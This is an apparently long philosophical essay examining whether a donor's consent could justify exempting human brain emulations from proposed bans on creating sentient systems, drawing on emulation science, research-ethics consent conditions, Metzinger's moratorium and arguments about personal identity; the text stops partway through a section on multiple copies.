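# Donor consent and self-emulation as an exception to bans on creating sentient systems

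## Brain emulation, consent and the proposed exception

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's mental functions if the theory behind it is right. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. Such a model might be sentient, meaning that it might have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Some philosophers have proposed a moratorium on creating any artificial system that might be sentient, which would include human emulations. But a human emulation derives from the brain of an identifiable person, the donor, who may have agreed to it or even asked for it. A consent exception would permit an otherwise banned emulation because the donor agreed. Judging this idea requires some knowledge of how people would make an emulation and what consent can do in general.

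### How an emulation is made

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A chatbot built from a dead person's messages is therefore not an emulation, even if the person consented to it.

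The first step in making a brain emulation is to preserve the brain. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, describe two broad approaches. Pure cryopreservation fills the tissue with antifreeze compounds and cools it into a glass-like solid without ice crystals. The other approach uses fixatives such as formaldehyde, which link proteins together and hold the fine structure in place very well but alter the tissue's chemistry. In every jurisdiction that McKenzie and colleagues know of, a team may start only after a health professional has pronounced legal death following cardiac arrest. By then the brain has lost its blood supply, and each further minute of delay damages it. After a long delay, the preservative solutions may not get through the blood vessels at all.

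Technicians then scan the preserved brain by cutting it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing each one under an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer so that ordinary light microscopes can show the same structures. The resulting data are also called "the scan", and anyone who holds them can keep, copy and reuse them.

Software then traces each neuron from image to image and reconstructs the connectome, the full wiring diagram. Human proofreaders correct the software's errors, which can take 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

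A wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how fast each cell responds, so in the modelling step researchers give every neuron a set of equations and look for parameter values that make it behave like the living cell. Ideally, they take these values from recordings of the same brain made while the donor was alive. This is nearly impossible for a human donor, because a modern probe records about 100 neurons at once, during surgery, for 10 to 20 minutes. Researchers would have to infer the rest of the brain's function from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues count among the field's unsolved problems.

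Finally, someone runs the model, connects it to a real or simulated body, compares its activity and behaviour with the original's, and returns to earlier steps to fix what is wrong. This repetition matters for consent because a working emulation would probably be preceded by several defective versions, each of them a running model of the donor's brain.

Scanning would almost certainly destroy the brain. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are too small for any instrument to image from outside a living head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging cannot resolve single neurons, and light microscopes lose cellular detail beyond a depth of roughly 1 to 1.5 millimetres in living mouse brain. X-ray imaging can image thicker pieces, but the largest X-ray project on the human brain uses slabs of dead tissue, and its resolution is too coarse to show synapses. Someone may find a gentler method,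 but with present methods a living donor who agreed to a scan would be agreeing to die.

### How far the work has come

Most of the progress has been on the fruit fly. In 2024 scientists published the complete connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a model based on it the same year. Each model neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which decays over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team fitted a single number, a strength common to all synapses, adjusting it until activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions were correct. That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model left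 out nearly all chemical modulation of the circuits.

A map of a male fly's brain followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, but say modelling a human brain remains out of reach.

| Tissue | Neurons | Connections | Share of the whole brain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | over 166,000 | 125 million | all of it | Januszewski and Jain |
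| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ (2024) | about 16,000 cells, 104 fully proofread | not given here | 0.00007% | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Whole human brain | about 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion (estimate) | no map exists | Zanichelli and colleagues |

A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly map. The data for the cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain imaged at 10 nanometres would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a million times as much.

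Human-scale models exist in a loose sense. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for some five minutes of biological time. They had no human connectome, so, as Schons explains, they extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, five to ten times too few. A researcher has therefore already served as donor to a human-scale model, though the scan was much too coarse to capture anything like a memory.

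The boldest claim came in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of the animal walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited result. The engineers connected Shiu's brain model and a separate model of the fly's visual system to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a few output neurons steer controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly brain activity should move the body. The system largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the visual activity shown in the video hardly affects what the fly does.

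Critics focused on the walking. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a nematode worm's 302-neuron connectome to a model of a fly's body and trained the network linking the two by trial and error. The resulting fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network attached in this way might do the same. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in the same article that the model is not a full copy of a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants emulation to succeed, makes the same criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, arguing that the body model produces the walking and the connectome acts as a switch.

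The sphinx also has weaknesses. Its peer reviewers wanted a comparison with shuffled or random wiring, which the group had not run. They also pointed out that a worm's nervous system produces rhythms too, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something real. Still, a system that walks like a fly with a worm's wiring inside shows that lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Eon's fly adds little evidence about emulation beyond the 2024 brain model inside it.

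Forecasts put human brain emulation decades away, but they are imprecise. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish and "likely a few decades" for people. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years on the date. He doubts that AI will speed this up very much, since the slow parts involve handling tissue.

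He also expects the first human emulations to be generic rather than copies of a particular person, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. The consent exception does not fit such an emulation well, since none of its many donors could claim to be consenting on her own behalf. Personal emulations, which the exception is about, would come later.

### What a volunteer could not know

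A prospective donor would presumably want to know first what it would be like for the emulation if something went wrong, but there is very little information to give her. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left consciousness and the preservation of personality out of the fullest technical survey of the field.

Some faults in an emulation are foreseeable. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) starts from the finding that reconstructions of a fly larva's brain miss some synapses. If memories reside in synapses, these omissions could erase or distort them, leaving the emulation with something like amnesia. How many memories it loses depends partly on how much computing time the operator is willing to pay for. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will work, so they describe what imperfect success might look like, and they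 discuss memory and skill more than suffering.

Brain chemistry is a concern for models of every size, from fly to human. Present models omit or oversimplify neuromodulators, including dopamine and serotonin, that psychiatric drugs act on in people. It is at least conceivable that an emulation could have its donor's memories intact and be in constant panic, or in pain with no bodily cause. No experiment bears on how likely this is.

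The operators could not settle this by watching the emulation either. The sphinx suggests that behaviour is a weak guide, and an emulation that could not speak or move properly might be unable to report distress. One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how its makers would have found out that their model was meaningless if they had not built it that way on purpose. With a human emulation, the same difficulty would be a moral one. Animal emulations will come first and may give some warning, but Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regarded their moral status as uncertain and proposed judging their treatment by analogy. Even if a mouse emulation groomed and fed normally, a human volunteer would still face much the same question.

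### What makes consent valid

In medicine and research ethics, a person's consent is valid only if it meets several conditions. Whoever proposes the procedure must tell her what it involves, how it may affect her, what the alternatives are and what remains unknown. She must understand this information as well as receive it. Patients in drug trials, for instance, often mistake the research for treatment designed around their own needs. Her choice must be voluntary, free of threats and of pressure that she cannot reasonably resist. She must also be competent, which means able to weigh the information and reach a decision when she consents. Finally, she must be able to withdraw. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges drew up at the trial of Nazi doctors, already gave the subject of an experiment the freedom to end it.

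Emulation makes at least two of these conditions hard to meet, most clearly the ability to withdraw. Once technicians have sliced the brain, the donor is dead and cannot change her mind. The emulation might withdraw, but only if it works well enough to form the wish and the operators have given it a way to stop.

Disclosure is harder to judge, because consent can be valid even when some risks are unknown. The first people to take a new drug accept risks that nobody can fully state, and ethics committees allow this if the volunteers know that much is unknown. A defender of the exception can say that the donor is in the same position, but with more unknowns. An opponent can reply that a drug trial has limits that an emulation may lack. Animal tests narrow down what the drug is likely to do, the possible harms are of familiar kinds, and they end when the subject dies, if not before. Whoever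 holds the scan could run an emulation for as long as the hardware lasts, and could start it again. For "I accept whatever happens" to count as consent here, it has to cover outcomes worse than anything in current consent forms.

Even perfect consent covers only the rights of the person who gives it. In moral philosophy, a claim is a right that one person holds against others, such as the right not to be cut open, and consent waives it. A patient who agrees to surgery waives her claim against being cut by the surgeon for the length of the operation. She cannot waive her sister's claim, even if the sister is an identical twin who shares her values and would very probably have agreed. One person may sometimes decide for another, as parents do for small children, but this proxy consent comes with a duty to serve the other person's interests, so it allows much less risk-taking than people are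 allowed with themselves.

### The exception as an argument

The case for a consent exception can now be set down in steps.

1. The ban exists mainly because making a sentient system may impose suffering on a being that never agreed to the risk.
2. A competent adult may take on even a grave risk if it is self-regarding, that is, if it falls only on the person who chose it.
3. A donor can validly consent to emulation, in spite of everything that she and the operators do not know.
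4. The donor's agreement counts as the emulation's own. (This is the claim of consent transfer.)
5. The agreement extends to what people will in fact do with the scan, including any later copy they run from it, and to changes of speed, editing and deletion.
6. Nobody else has a claim that the emulation would violate, and regulators can tell genuine consent from consent laundering, the use of agreement from one party, or for one purpose, to make a harm to another party or another use look legitimate.
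7. Therefore the ban should permit an emulation to which the donor has validly consented.

The conclusion needs all six premises. The second is the most familiar, but it has exceptions. No modern legal system lets people sell themselves into slavery, even if they sincerely want to. The argument depends most on the fourth. If the emulation is the donor continuing in another medium, her earlier consent is also its own. If it is a new person who remembers the donor's life, she has volunteered someone else, and permission would have to come from another source. Possible sources are proxy consent and assent after waking, in which the emulation agrees to having been made or to continuing. But it can give that assent only after it has already been exposed to the risk.

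### Three cases

How well the premises hold up depends a good deal on who the donor is, and three donors will serve to test them.

The first is a dying patient who asks for preservation as soon as the law allows, in the hope of being emulated. She loses little when her brain is destroyed, since she would soon lose it anyway. But if she has dementia, it gradually destroys both the memories an emulation is supposed to carry and her competence to agree to one, so the best time to decide may come well before she is ready to die. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody yet has good guidelines on how much degeneration makes preservation futile. Fear of death may also lead her to mistake an experiment for a treatment that will save her.

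The second donor is a healthy researcher who works on emulation and wants to be the subject of her own project. She is as well informed as anyone could be, understands what she is agreeing to as well as anyone could, and is not under pressure from illness. But a destructive scan would end her life decades early, and it is not allowed at present because preservation must wait for legal death. She can consent now to a scan after she dies of another cause, or hope for a method that spares the brain. If she were scanned by such a method, she would live alongside her emulation, and it would be odd for her to say that whatever it suffers is happening to her.

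The third is a cryonics patient. Years ago he signed an agreement with a company that stores people in the hope of reviving them. He may have expected to wake in a repaired body and never have considered being emulated on a computer. At best he gave broad consent, which is agreement in advance to a range of future uses, but he did not specifically consent to emulation. Nobody can explain the risks to him now or ask whether he has changed his mind. His brain may also be in the worst condition of the three, because cryonics organisations have traditionally preserved anyone they could recover, sometimes after long delays, and that would make his emulation the most likely to be faulty.

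## The reasons for banning sentient systems and which of them consent can answer

In 2013, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger set out the idea behind the best-known proposal for a ban in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*. He argued that people should not create conscious suffering in artificial systems, or even risk its emergence, "unless we have good reasons to do so". He asks the reader to imagine being on an ethics committee that receives an application to breed human infants with cognitive disabilities, for research that might one day help psychiatric patients. Everyone would hope that the committee turns it down. Metzinger predicts that the first conscious machines would be in a similar position to those infants. Engineering errors would leave them half-blind and half-deaf, and they would probably have many negative emotions that their makers might not recognise.

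Signed consent forms from the egg and sperm donors would not improve the application. A defender of the consent exception therefore has to explain why the donor of a brain scan is different. The obvious answer is that she expects to wake up as the emulation. Her request might then be one of the "good reasons" that the principle allows.

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, went much further and demanded a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The moratorium covers consciousness of any kind, happy or unhappy, whereas the 2013 principle concerned suffering. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, sets out the reasoning in three premises. The first is that we should not risk a second explosion of suffering on Earth (the first was biological evolution) until we understand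 consciousness and suffering far better. The second is that we have no good theory of either, so nobody can calculate the risk. The third is that it is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

### What the moratorium would cover

The words "knowingly risks" greatly widen the ban. A laboratory that emulates a brain to study memory falls under it if its staff know that consciousness might result, even if they aren't trying to produce it. How likely consciousness has to be is a separate question. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that even a risk far below 0.1% is too large to ignore. With a threshold that low, the ban could cover an insect emulation, and it would be hard to exempt any human emulation.

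Metzinger seems to want something milder in practice than his 2021 wording suggests. In the podcast interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (Sentience Institute, 2022), he said the moratorium would not stop machine learning. It would withhold resources from projects that target artificial consciousness or knowingly risk it, and he would spend more on consciousness research. He did not think anyone could forbid accidents by well-meaning researchers who did not know what they were making. A rule that only withheld public grants would not stop a private company with wealthy customers, and such a company is a likely seller of personal emulations.

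The interviewer also asked whether the moratorium should include whole brain emulation, genetically enhanced humans and brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Metzinger answered only about organoids, but the wording of the ban seems to cover emulation too. It applies to "post-biotic" systems, his term for systems that no longer fit the division into natural and artificial, and a computer model of an evolved brain is a clear example. Its makers also couldn't claim ignorance, because a patient who asks for emulation so that she can go on living is asking for a conscious emulation, and her consent form would be evidence that everyone involved knew it.

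Under the 2021 proposal, further research could lead to repeal before 2050, a longer ban, or finer rules about which kinds of experience people may create. In the interview with the Sentience Institute, Metzinger described one way to revise the ban, which is to find something that consciousness requires and exempt the systems that lack it. A human emulation could not qualify for this exemption, because its makers are trying to reproduce whatever the donor's brain has. Krzanowski takes four conditions for suffering from the 2021 paper: a system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have negative states, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations. A faithful human emulation would meet all four, since its donor did.

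An exception for emulations would therefore need some other basis. The interviewer suggested an exception for using AI to understand itself, but Metzinger was doubtful. He asked what gives us the right to make another class of conscious beings suffer for problems we caused, and compared them to laboratory mice, which never benefit from the drugs tested on them. This objection applies to a company that wants to run a patient's emulation as cheap labour, but not obviously to a patient who wants emulation for her own sake, provided she and the emulation are the same person.

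### Krzanowski's objection

Krzanowski thinks that the argument rests on a category error, like saying that the number two is blue. On his reading, Metzinger assigns the capacity to suffer, a property of living animals, to imaginary machines, then treats his conclusion about them as a fact about real machines and demands action on it. Krzanowski also thinks that underlying this argument is an assumption of "cognitive equivalence", that any conscious system has the same mental capacities as a human being, whatever its material and history. He would rather read the moratorium as a manifesto against uncontrolled AI development, and he agrees with it in that form.

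Nobody has shown that a machine can suffer, as the objection says, but Metzinger's argument needs only a serious possibility that one can. Krzanowski grants that there is "some truth" in the view that it is safer to assume suffering. Metzinger also does not seem to hold the full equivalence assumption, since he wrote in 2025 that not all conscious systems can suffer. Krzanowski replies to the safety argument that every advanced field of AI involves similar ignorance and that nobody calls for a halt to those fields. The second claim was already untrue when he wrote it, because a widely signed open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models.

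The charge that we are wrongly assuming a machine's inner life would resemble ours is weakest against emulations. That assumption is a leap for a robot of some new design, but an emulation's makers set out to reproduce the organisation of a brain that certainly could suffer. Krzanowski might reply that computers are not the kind of thing that can feel. If he is right, the ban has no purpose and nobody needs an exception to it, so his objection cannot help someone who accepts the ban and wants to exempt consenting donors.

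### Bans on creation and laws on personhood

As of October 2026, no country appears to have banned creating sentient systems. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that he never expected anyone to act on his proposal, although surveys suggest that many people would support such a ban.

In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny artificial intelligence legal personhood, the status of having legal rights and duties of one's own. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also declare AI systems non-sentient for legal purposes. These measures determine how the law would regard a sentient system, but they do not prohibit anyone from making one.

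Neither the Idaho nor the Utah statute mentions brain emulations, so a court would have to decide whether the statutes cover them. A lawyer for an emulation could argue that it is a human being in a new medium, not an artificial intelligence. But both statutes also deny legal personhood to inanimate objects, and the state could argue that a computer is an inanimate object. If the state won, the emulation could not own the donor's house, sue the company running the emulation, or go to court in its own name to enforce a promise to switch it off.

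An emulation denied legal personhood could still have some protection. Animals are not legal persons, but cruelty laws protect many of them, and a legislature could pass a similar law for emulations. The Ohio approach would make this harder, because a court might have to treat an emulation as incapable of suffering however clearly it complained. Someone worried about artificial suffering would want the opposite of these laws, which let people create the being but remove one of the main ways to protect it.

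### Suffering

Most people would probably give the new being's suffering as the main reason for a ban, and it is the reason that consent has the best chance of answering. Whether consent does answer it depends on consent transfer, the claim that the donor's agreement counts as the emulation's own. Philosophers disagree about that claim.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate what the suffering might involve by imagining a company that builds an emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of eager volunteers. Emma starts as an incoherent average of many brains. She reaches something like dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and coherent thought takes another million years. The company then trains her to be safe and useful. It induces fear and anxiety when she has unwanted thoughts, erases her memory,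 deceives her about where she is, and deletes many versions of her. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story, and the donors' enthusiasm plays no part in their assessment.

Emma is not the best test of a consent exception because she was made from thousands of donors. Suppose instead that she came from one willing donor whose consent carried over. Some of the ten wrongs would then look less serious. Bradley and Saad call Emma's creation wrongful partly because the company made her for its own purposes and could foresee harms that were not for her benefit. A dying patient's emulation, however, might be made entirely for her sake. The patient could also agree in advance to confinement and close monitoring, as volunteers in some medical trials do. It is much harder to see how she could agree to "disenfranchisement", the permanent loss of any say in the rules she lives under. It is also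 unclear whether she could agree to have her beliefs rewritten until she approved of her treatment. Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that operators obtain by deceiving and reshaping the emulation, and their objection is also a reason for caution about assent given after waking.

Even in the single donor's case, consent given beforehand may not justify suffering that the emulation can't understand at the time. Bradley and Saad accept that some suffering is good on balance, such as a runner's pain when it makes finishing a race more of an achievement. A donor might think of a few confused months after waking the same way. But the runner knows during the race why she is in pain, whereas an emulation with damaged memory might not know why it was suffering or that anyone had agreed to it.

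The company might promise the emulation a long and pleasant life to make up for a bad start. Bradley and Saad doubt that later pleasure cancels a wrong even within one life, and they deny that pleasure in one life can cancel a wrong done in another. If the versions that engineers deleted during development were separate subjects, a pleasant life for the version that works would not compensate them for being deleted to produce it.

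### Copying

In the interview with the Sentience Institute, Metzinger said that "cascades of copies" could make suffering grow uncontrollably on ordinary computers on Earth. Bradley and Saad explain why a company would want so many copies. Developing an emulation would take vastly more computing power than running it, so a company with a working emulation could profit by selling its labour on a large scale. In their story, the company puts Emma through about 10 million subjective years of training in under two calendar years, and later runs many copies for a combined 10 billion or so more.

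Consent to emulation does not answer this worry. A donor might sincerely accept the risk of one bad life without understanding what it would mean to accept a million. A limit on numbers makes an exception less dangerous. If each consenting donor could have only one running emulation, the total would never exceed the number of donors, and a small exception would not cause the explosion that Metzinger fears. But the limit would protect just as well if nobody had consented, and it would have to hold for as long as anyone kept the scan. Metzinger also raised the possibility of a blackmailer who threatens to make a billion simulated individuals suffer. A thief with a stolen scan and enough hardware could make such a threat whatever the donor had consented to.

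### Lack of legal protection

Metzinger complained in 2013 that possible artificial subjects have no representatives on ethics committees or in any legal or political institution. The people who discuss their treatment are not artificial subjects themselves, and some stand to gain from using them.

Consent helps a little here, because a human emulation would have a donor who could make arrangements for it before the scan. She could name a guardian, set money aside for its upkeep, and write down when she would want it stopped. Her relatives might also take an interest in the emulation, while a newly designed machine would have no relatives to do so. The healthy researcher could make these arrangements especially well, and if a future method let her survive the scan, she could keep arguing for the emulation herself. The cryonics patient is in a much weaker position, because he made his arrangements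 with a different future in mind and the people who knew him may have died by the time anyone runs his scan.

However, a guardian can protect an emulation only if a court will hear her, and under a statute like Idaho's or Utah's the court might reply that there is nobody for her to represent. The donor's signature might even make things worse, because a company accused of cruelty could produce the form and say that the emulation had agreed to everything, while the emulation had no standing to disagree. So consent weakens this reason for a ban where the law already gives emulations some protection, but elsewhere it may mainly protect the company.

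### Harm to society

Metzinger returned to the subject in 2025 without repeating his demand for a ban. He now regards "social hallucinations" as the most immediate danger, in which large numbers of people come to believe machines are conscious when the scientific evidence suggests they very probably are not. He fears for individual mental health and public debate, and thinks religious or populist movements might form to defend the machines' supposed rights. One of his suggestions is to stop language models from using the word "I". He also thinks conscious systems would arguably be much more dangerous to people than unconscious ones, since consciousness might make them more flexible and give them stronger motives.

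A donor cannot waive other people's claims, so her consent does not address these harms and may add to the first. An emulation with a dead woman's name, voice and memories, and her signed statement that she expected to wake up in this form, would be about the most convincing case for machine consciousness anyone could produce. It would be just as convincing if the emulation felt nothing. If it was conscious, the public would have to accept that some apparent minds on computers are real but most are not. Neither problem is necessarily a reason to forbid a handful of emulations, since society tolerates many sources of confusion. But a regulator would have to weigh them separately, without regard to the donor's wishes.

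### Whether anyone could tell

The remaining reason for a ban is that a new being might suffer without anyone noticing. Metzinger pointed out that a system with experiences and a system without them might look the same to any observer. Human emulations have an advantage over other artificial minds here. A working emulation and a chatbot could both say that their leg hurts, but the chatbot would say it because people have written many similar sentences. The emulation would say it through a copy of the mechanism that made the donor say such things when her leg hurt.

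The Emma story takes this idea from its writers' earlier work on preventing digital suffering. That work starts with a person whose experiences we can know something about. Imagine that surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that does exactly the same job, then another, until the whole brain is digital. Suppose that her experiences were very different at the end, so that she now saw green where she used to see red. Then the change must have happened over some short stretch of the series. The surgeons could switch back and forth across that stretch, and her experience would flip between red and green. But she would notice nothing and report nothing, because the functional relations in her brain would have stayed the same. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so the digital brain, if it is conscious at all, probably has experiences much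 like the original's.

In practice, the two philosophers would let people create an advanced digital mind only if such a gradual series of replacements could connect it to a normally functioning human. The replacements would only have to be possible under the laws of nature, and no one would have to carry them out. Operators would then watch the system for the functional signs of suffering that neuroscience has found in people, and keep it out of those states. Emulation suits this plan far better than machine learning, because there is no reason to expect machine learning to produce anything organised like a brain. An emulation might even be easier to monitor than a patient in one respect, since its operators could in principle inspect every simulated neuron, even when the emulation could not speak.

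This is probably the best argument for treating human emulations differently from other artificial minds, but it depends very little on consent. The likeness between the emulation and the donor would be just as informative if she had refused. A willing donor could, however, let researchers record her brain and her descriptions of pain, fear and calm while she was alive, and agree with them on signals that the emulation should give if something was wrong.

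However, the argument applies only to a digital brain that matches the original in all the functional detail that determines behaviour. Early emulations would not, and they are the ones most likely to suffer in ways nobody expects. A model that leaves out dopamine and serotonin may also lack the signs of distress that operators had learned to look for in people. Somebody would have to establish the match before running the emulation, because running it creates the risk. The two philosophers recognise this difficulty and call for theoretical methods of checking, which do not yet exist. The fly that walked with a worm's wiring suggests that watching behaviour would be a poor substitute.

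In their later paper, Bradley and Saad are less reassuring and warn of "alien harms", forms of suffering that no human can undergo or imagine. They think an emulation might come to suffer such harms because of the strange process that formed it, even though it started from human brains. Their earlier argument concerned close functional copies, so the warning is consistent with it, but it suggests that an emulation could become harder to understand the longer its operators adjusted it.

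In an interview with the Sentience Institute, Metzinger mentions the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's proposal that consciousness may require a metabolism, and notes how closely human minds depend on hormones and the immune system. If Boden is right, an emulation might report agony and feel nothing. That would be a moral relief, but it would also mean that the emulation's reports, which were supposed to be the advantage of emulation, were not evidence of experience.

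The argument also fits some donors better than others. It starts from normally functioning people and leaves out those with cognitive impairments or psychiatric disorders, although it might extend to some whose experiences are still accessible to others. The healthy researcher qualifies easily. The dying patient qualifies if her mind is intact, but perhaps not if she has advanced dementia. The cryonics patient may have been mentally healthy when he signed, but an emulation of his damaged brain might not match the person he had been. Operators would then know less about his emulation's experiences than about the others', and he had also agreed to less than the other donors.

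## Philosophical arguments on whether the donor's consent binds the copy

The American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt defended consent transfer in her 2011 essay *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). She argues that a "mindclone", a digital copy of a living person, is the same person as the original, existing in a brain and in software at once, so the original's request is the only consent needed. She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery, except that it happens outside the body. A patient may authorise one operation on her face or twenty-two, until her friends hardly recognise her, and we accept that this is her own business. In Rothblatt's view, if the mindclone wakes up in pain or afraid, the pain and fear belong to someone who already existed and asked for the procedure.

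Rothblatt also thinks a review board could consent on a mindclone's behalf, but the same-person argument makes the board unnecessary. She does not extend the argument to digital beings that copy nobody, because making one is not a way of changing oneself. Her position therefore closely matches the proposed exception. It fits emulations better than it fits her own mindclones, which start from "mindfiles" (stored records of a person) rather than a brain scan.

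The surgery comparison assumes what it needs to prove, that the donor and the mindclone are the same person. Everyone agrees that a patient is still the same person after twenty-two operations. But mindcloning may result in two people, and only the mindclone would feel what happens to it.

### The case for rescue

Rothblatt's argument is more persuasive when the donor is dying. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, tells the story of a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain. A surgeon offers to cool the brain to 10°C and stop its blood flow for an hour, during which no neurons will signal. The man reasons that a person whose brain activity has stopped is dead and cannot come back, so he refuses, and a week later the aneurysm kills him. Years later his son learns that the operation works and concludes that his father died of bad philosophy. Surgeons have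 actually used this operation since the late 1950s, and there are hundreds of reports of patients who went on to live normal lives. Hayworth expects our grandchildren to say the same about people who turned down brain preservation and uploading as the son said about his father.

If a person can survive as her copy, a ban on emulation stops some dying people from being saved. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, observes that a ban on copying ends the life of somebody who will die without being copied as surely as shooting her would, although he does not think the two are morally equivalent. We normally let dying people try gruelling treatments that are unlikely to work. To stop this patient from being copied, a government would need a better reason than the risk that she will suffer.

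However, the aneurysm patients woke up with their original brains. Their recovery shows that a person can survive an hour without brain activity, but not that she can survive having her brain sliced up and a model of it run somewhere else.

To close this gap, Hayworth distinguishes two senses of "self". The point-of-view self is a person's experience from moment to moment. He thinks hardly anything in it is unique to that person, since two people standing in the same corner of a room see nearly the same thing. The memory self is everything the person has learned, including skills and habits of perception as well as facts and episodes. He cites Clive Wearing, a man with severe brain damage who has lost the memories of his past and repeatedly writes in his notebook that he has just become conscious for the first time. While Wearing plays the piano, he seems entirely normal and apparently notices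 nothing missing. Hayworth concludes that the memory self makes someone a particular person. The brain stores it in its wiring, so a good emulation would have it too.

He also says that science cannot settle which of the two selves to identify with, and that how we weigh them is a personal preference. This is a large concession about consent, because even if a donor can decide for herself what counts as living on, her preference cannot determine whether somebody else gets hurt.

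*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a different difficulty for the rescue argument. People who think uploading would work usually hold that identity is just a matter of psychological or physical patterns. But if the philosopher Derek Parfit is right, survival on that view does not matter in the way most people think it does. A dying patient might reply that she would still care very much whether somebody with her memories and plans carried on. That wish seems reasonable to me, but the ban would then deny her something closer to an excellent successor than to a rescue.

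### Whether the donor survives

The neuron-by-neuron replacement described earlier gives some reason to expect that a perfect emulation would have experiences like the donor's. But that likeness would not by itself make the emulation the same person as the donor. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Philosophers call the two qualitatively identical (alike in every respect) but not numerically identical (one and the same).

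Chalmers gives one argument that a person would survive uploading and one that they would not. In the argument against survival, a scanner copies Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on the computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. DigiDave would have been exactly the same if the scanner had destroyed Dave's brain, so it is hard to see how the destruction could have made him Dave.

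The argument for survival again uses gradual replacement, with surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month. No single replacement seems to kill him, so after 100 months he is still Dave, with an entirely artificial brain. The surgeons could instead do it in hours, in seconds or all at once. If speed makes no difference, Dave survives instant replacement too. Chalmers leans towards survival, but says he would hesitate before having a destructive upload himself.

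The weak point is the step from slow to fast replacement, which Weber attacks in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. An ordinary object persists partly because its earlier states cause its later ones, a relation metaphysicians call immanent causation. New parts need time to become established. Weber imagines an object with 100 parts in which a new part takes three units of time to do so. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 established parts after ten units, and replacing ten per unit leaves 70. Replacing all of them at once leaves none, and nothing in the old object directly produces the next state of the new one. This would explain why a tree survives growing new leaves but would not survive the instant replacement of every cell.

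Weber finds it plausible that a person lasts only as long as the physical system that supports her mind. On this view, she could survive gradual replacement of her neurons but not scan-and-copy. He does not claim to have proved this, and concludes only that it is rational to prefer the gradual method. But emulation researchers propose scanning, and no one knows how to replace neurons one at a time. If Weber is right, the most convincing argument for survival concerns a procedure that donors are unlikely to be offered.

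#### The multiplicity objection

An operator can run a scan twice. Suppose emulations A and B wake up in separate rooms. If both are the donor, then A is B, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But A might have a headache that B does not feel, so A is not B. At most one of them is the donor, and since no difference between them could settle which, it seems that neither is. It would also be strange if A became the donor merely because the operator decided not to start B.

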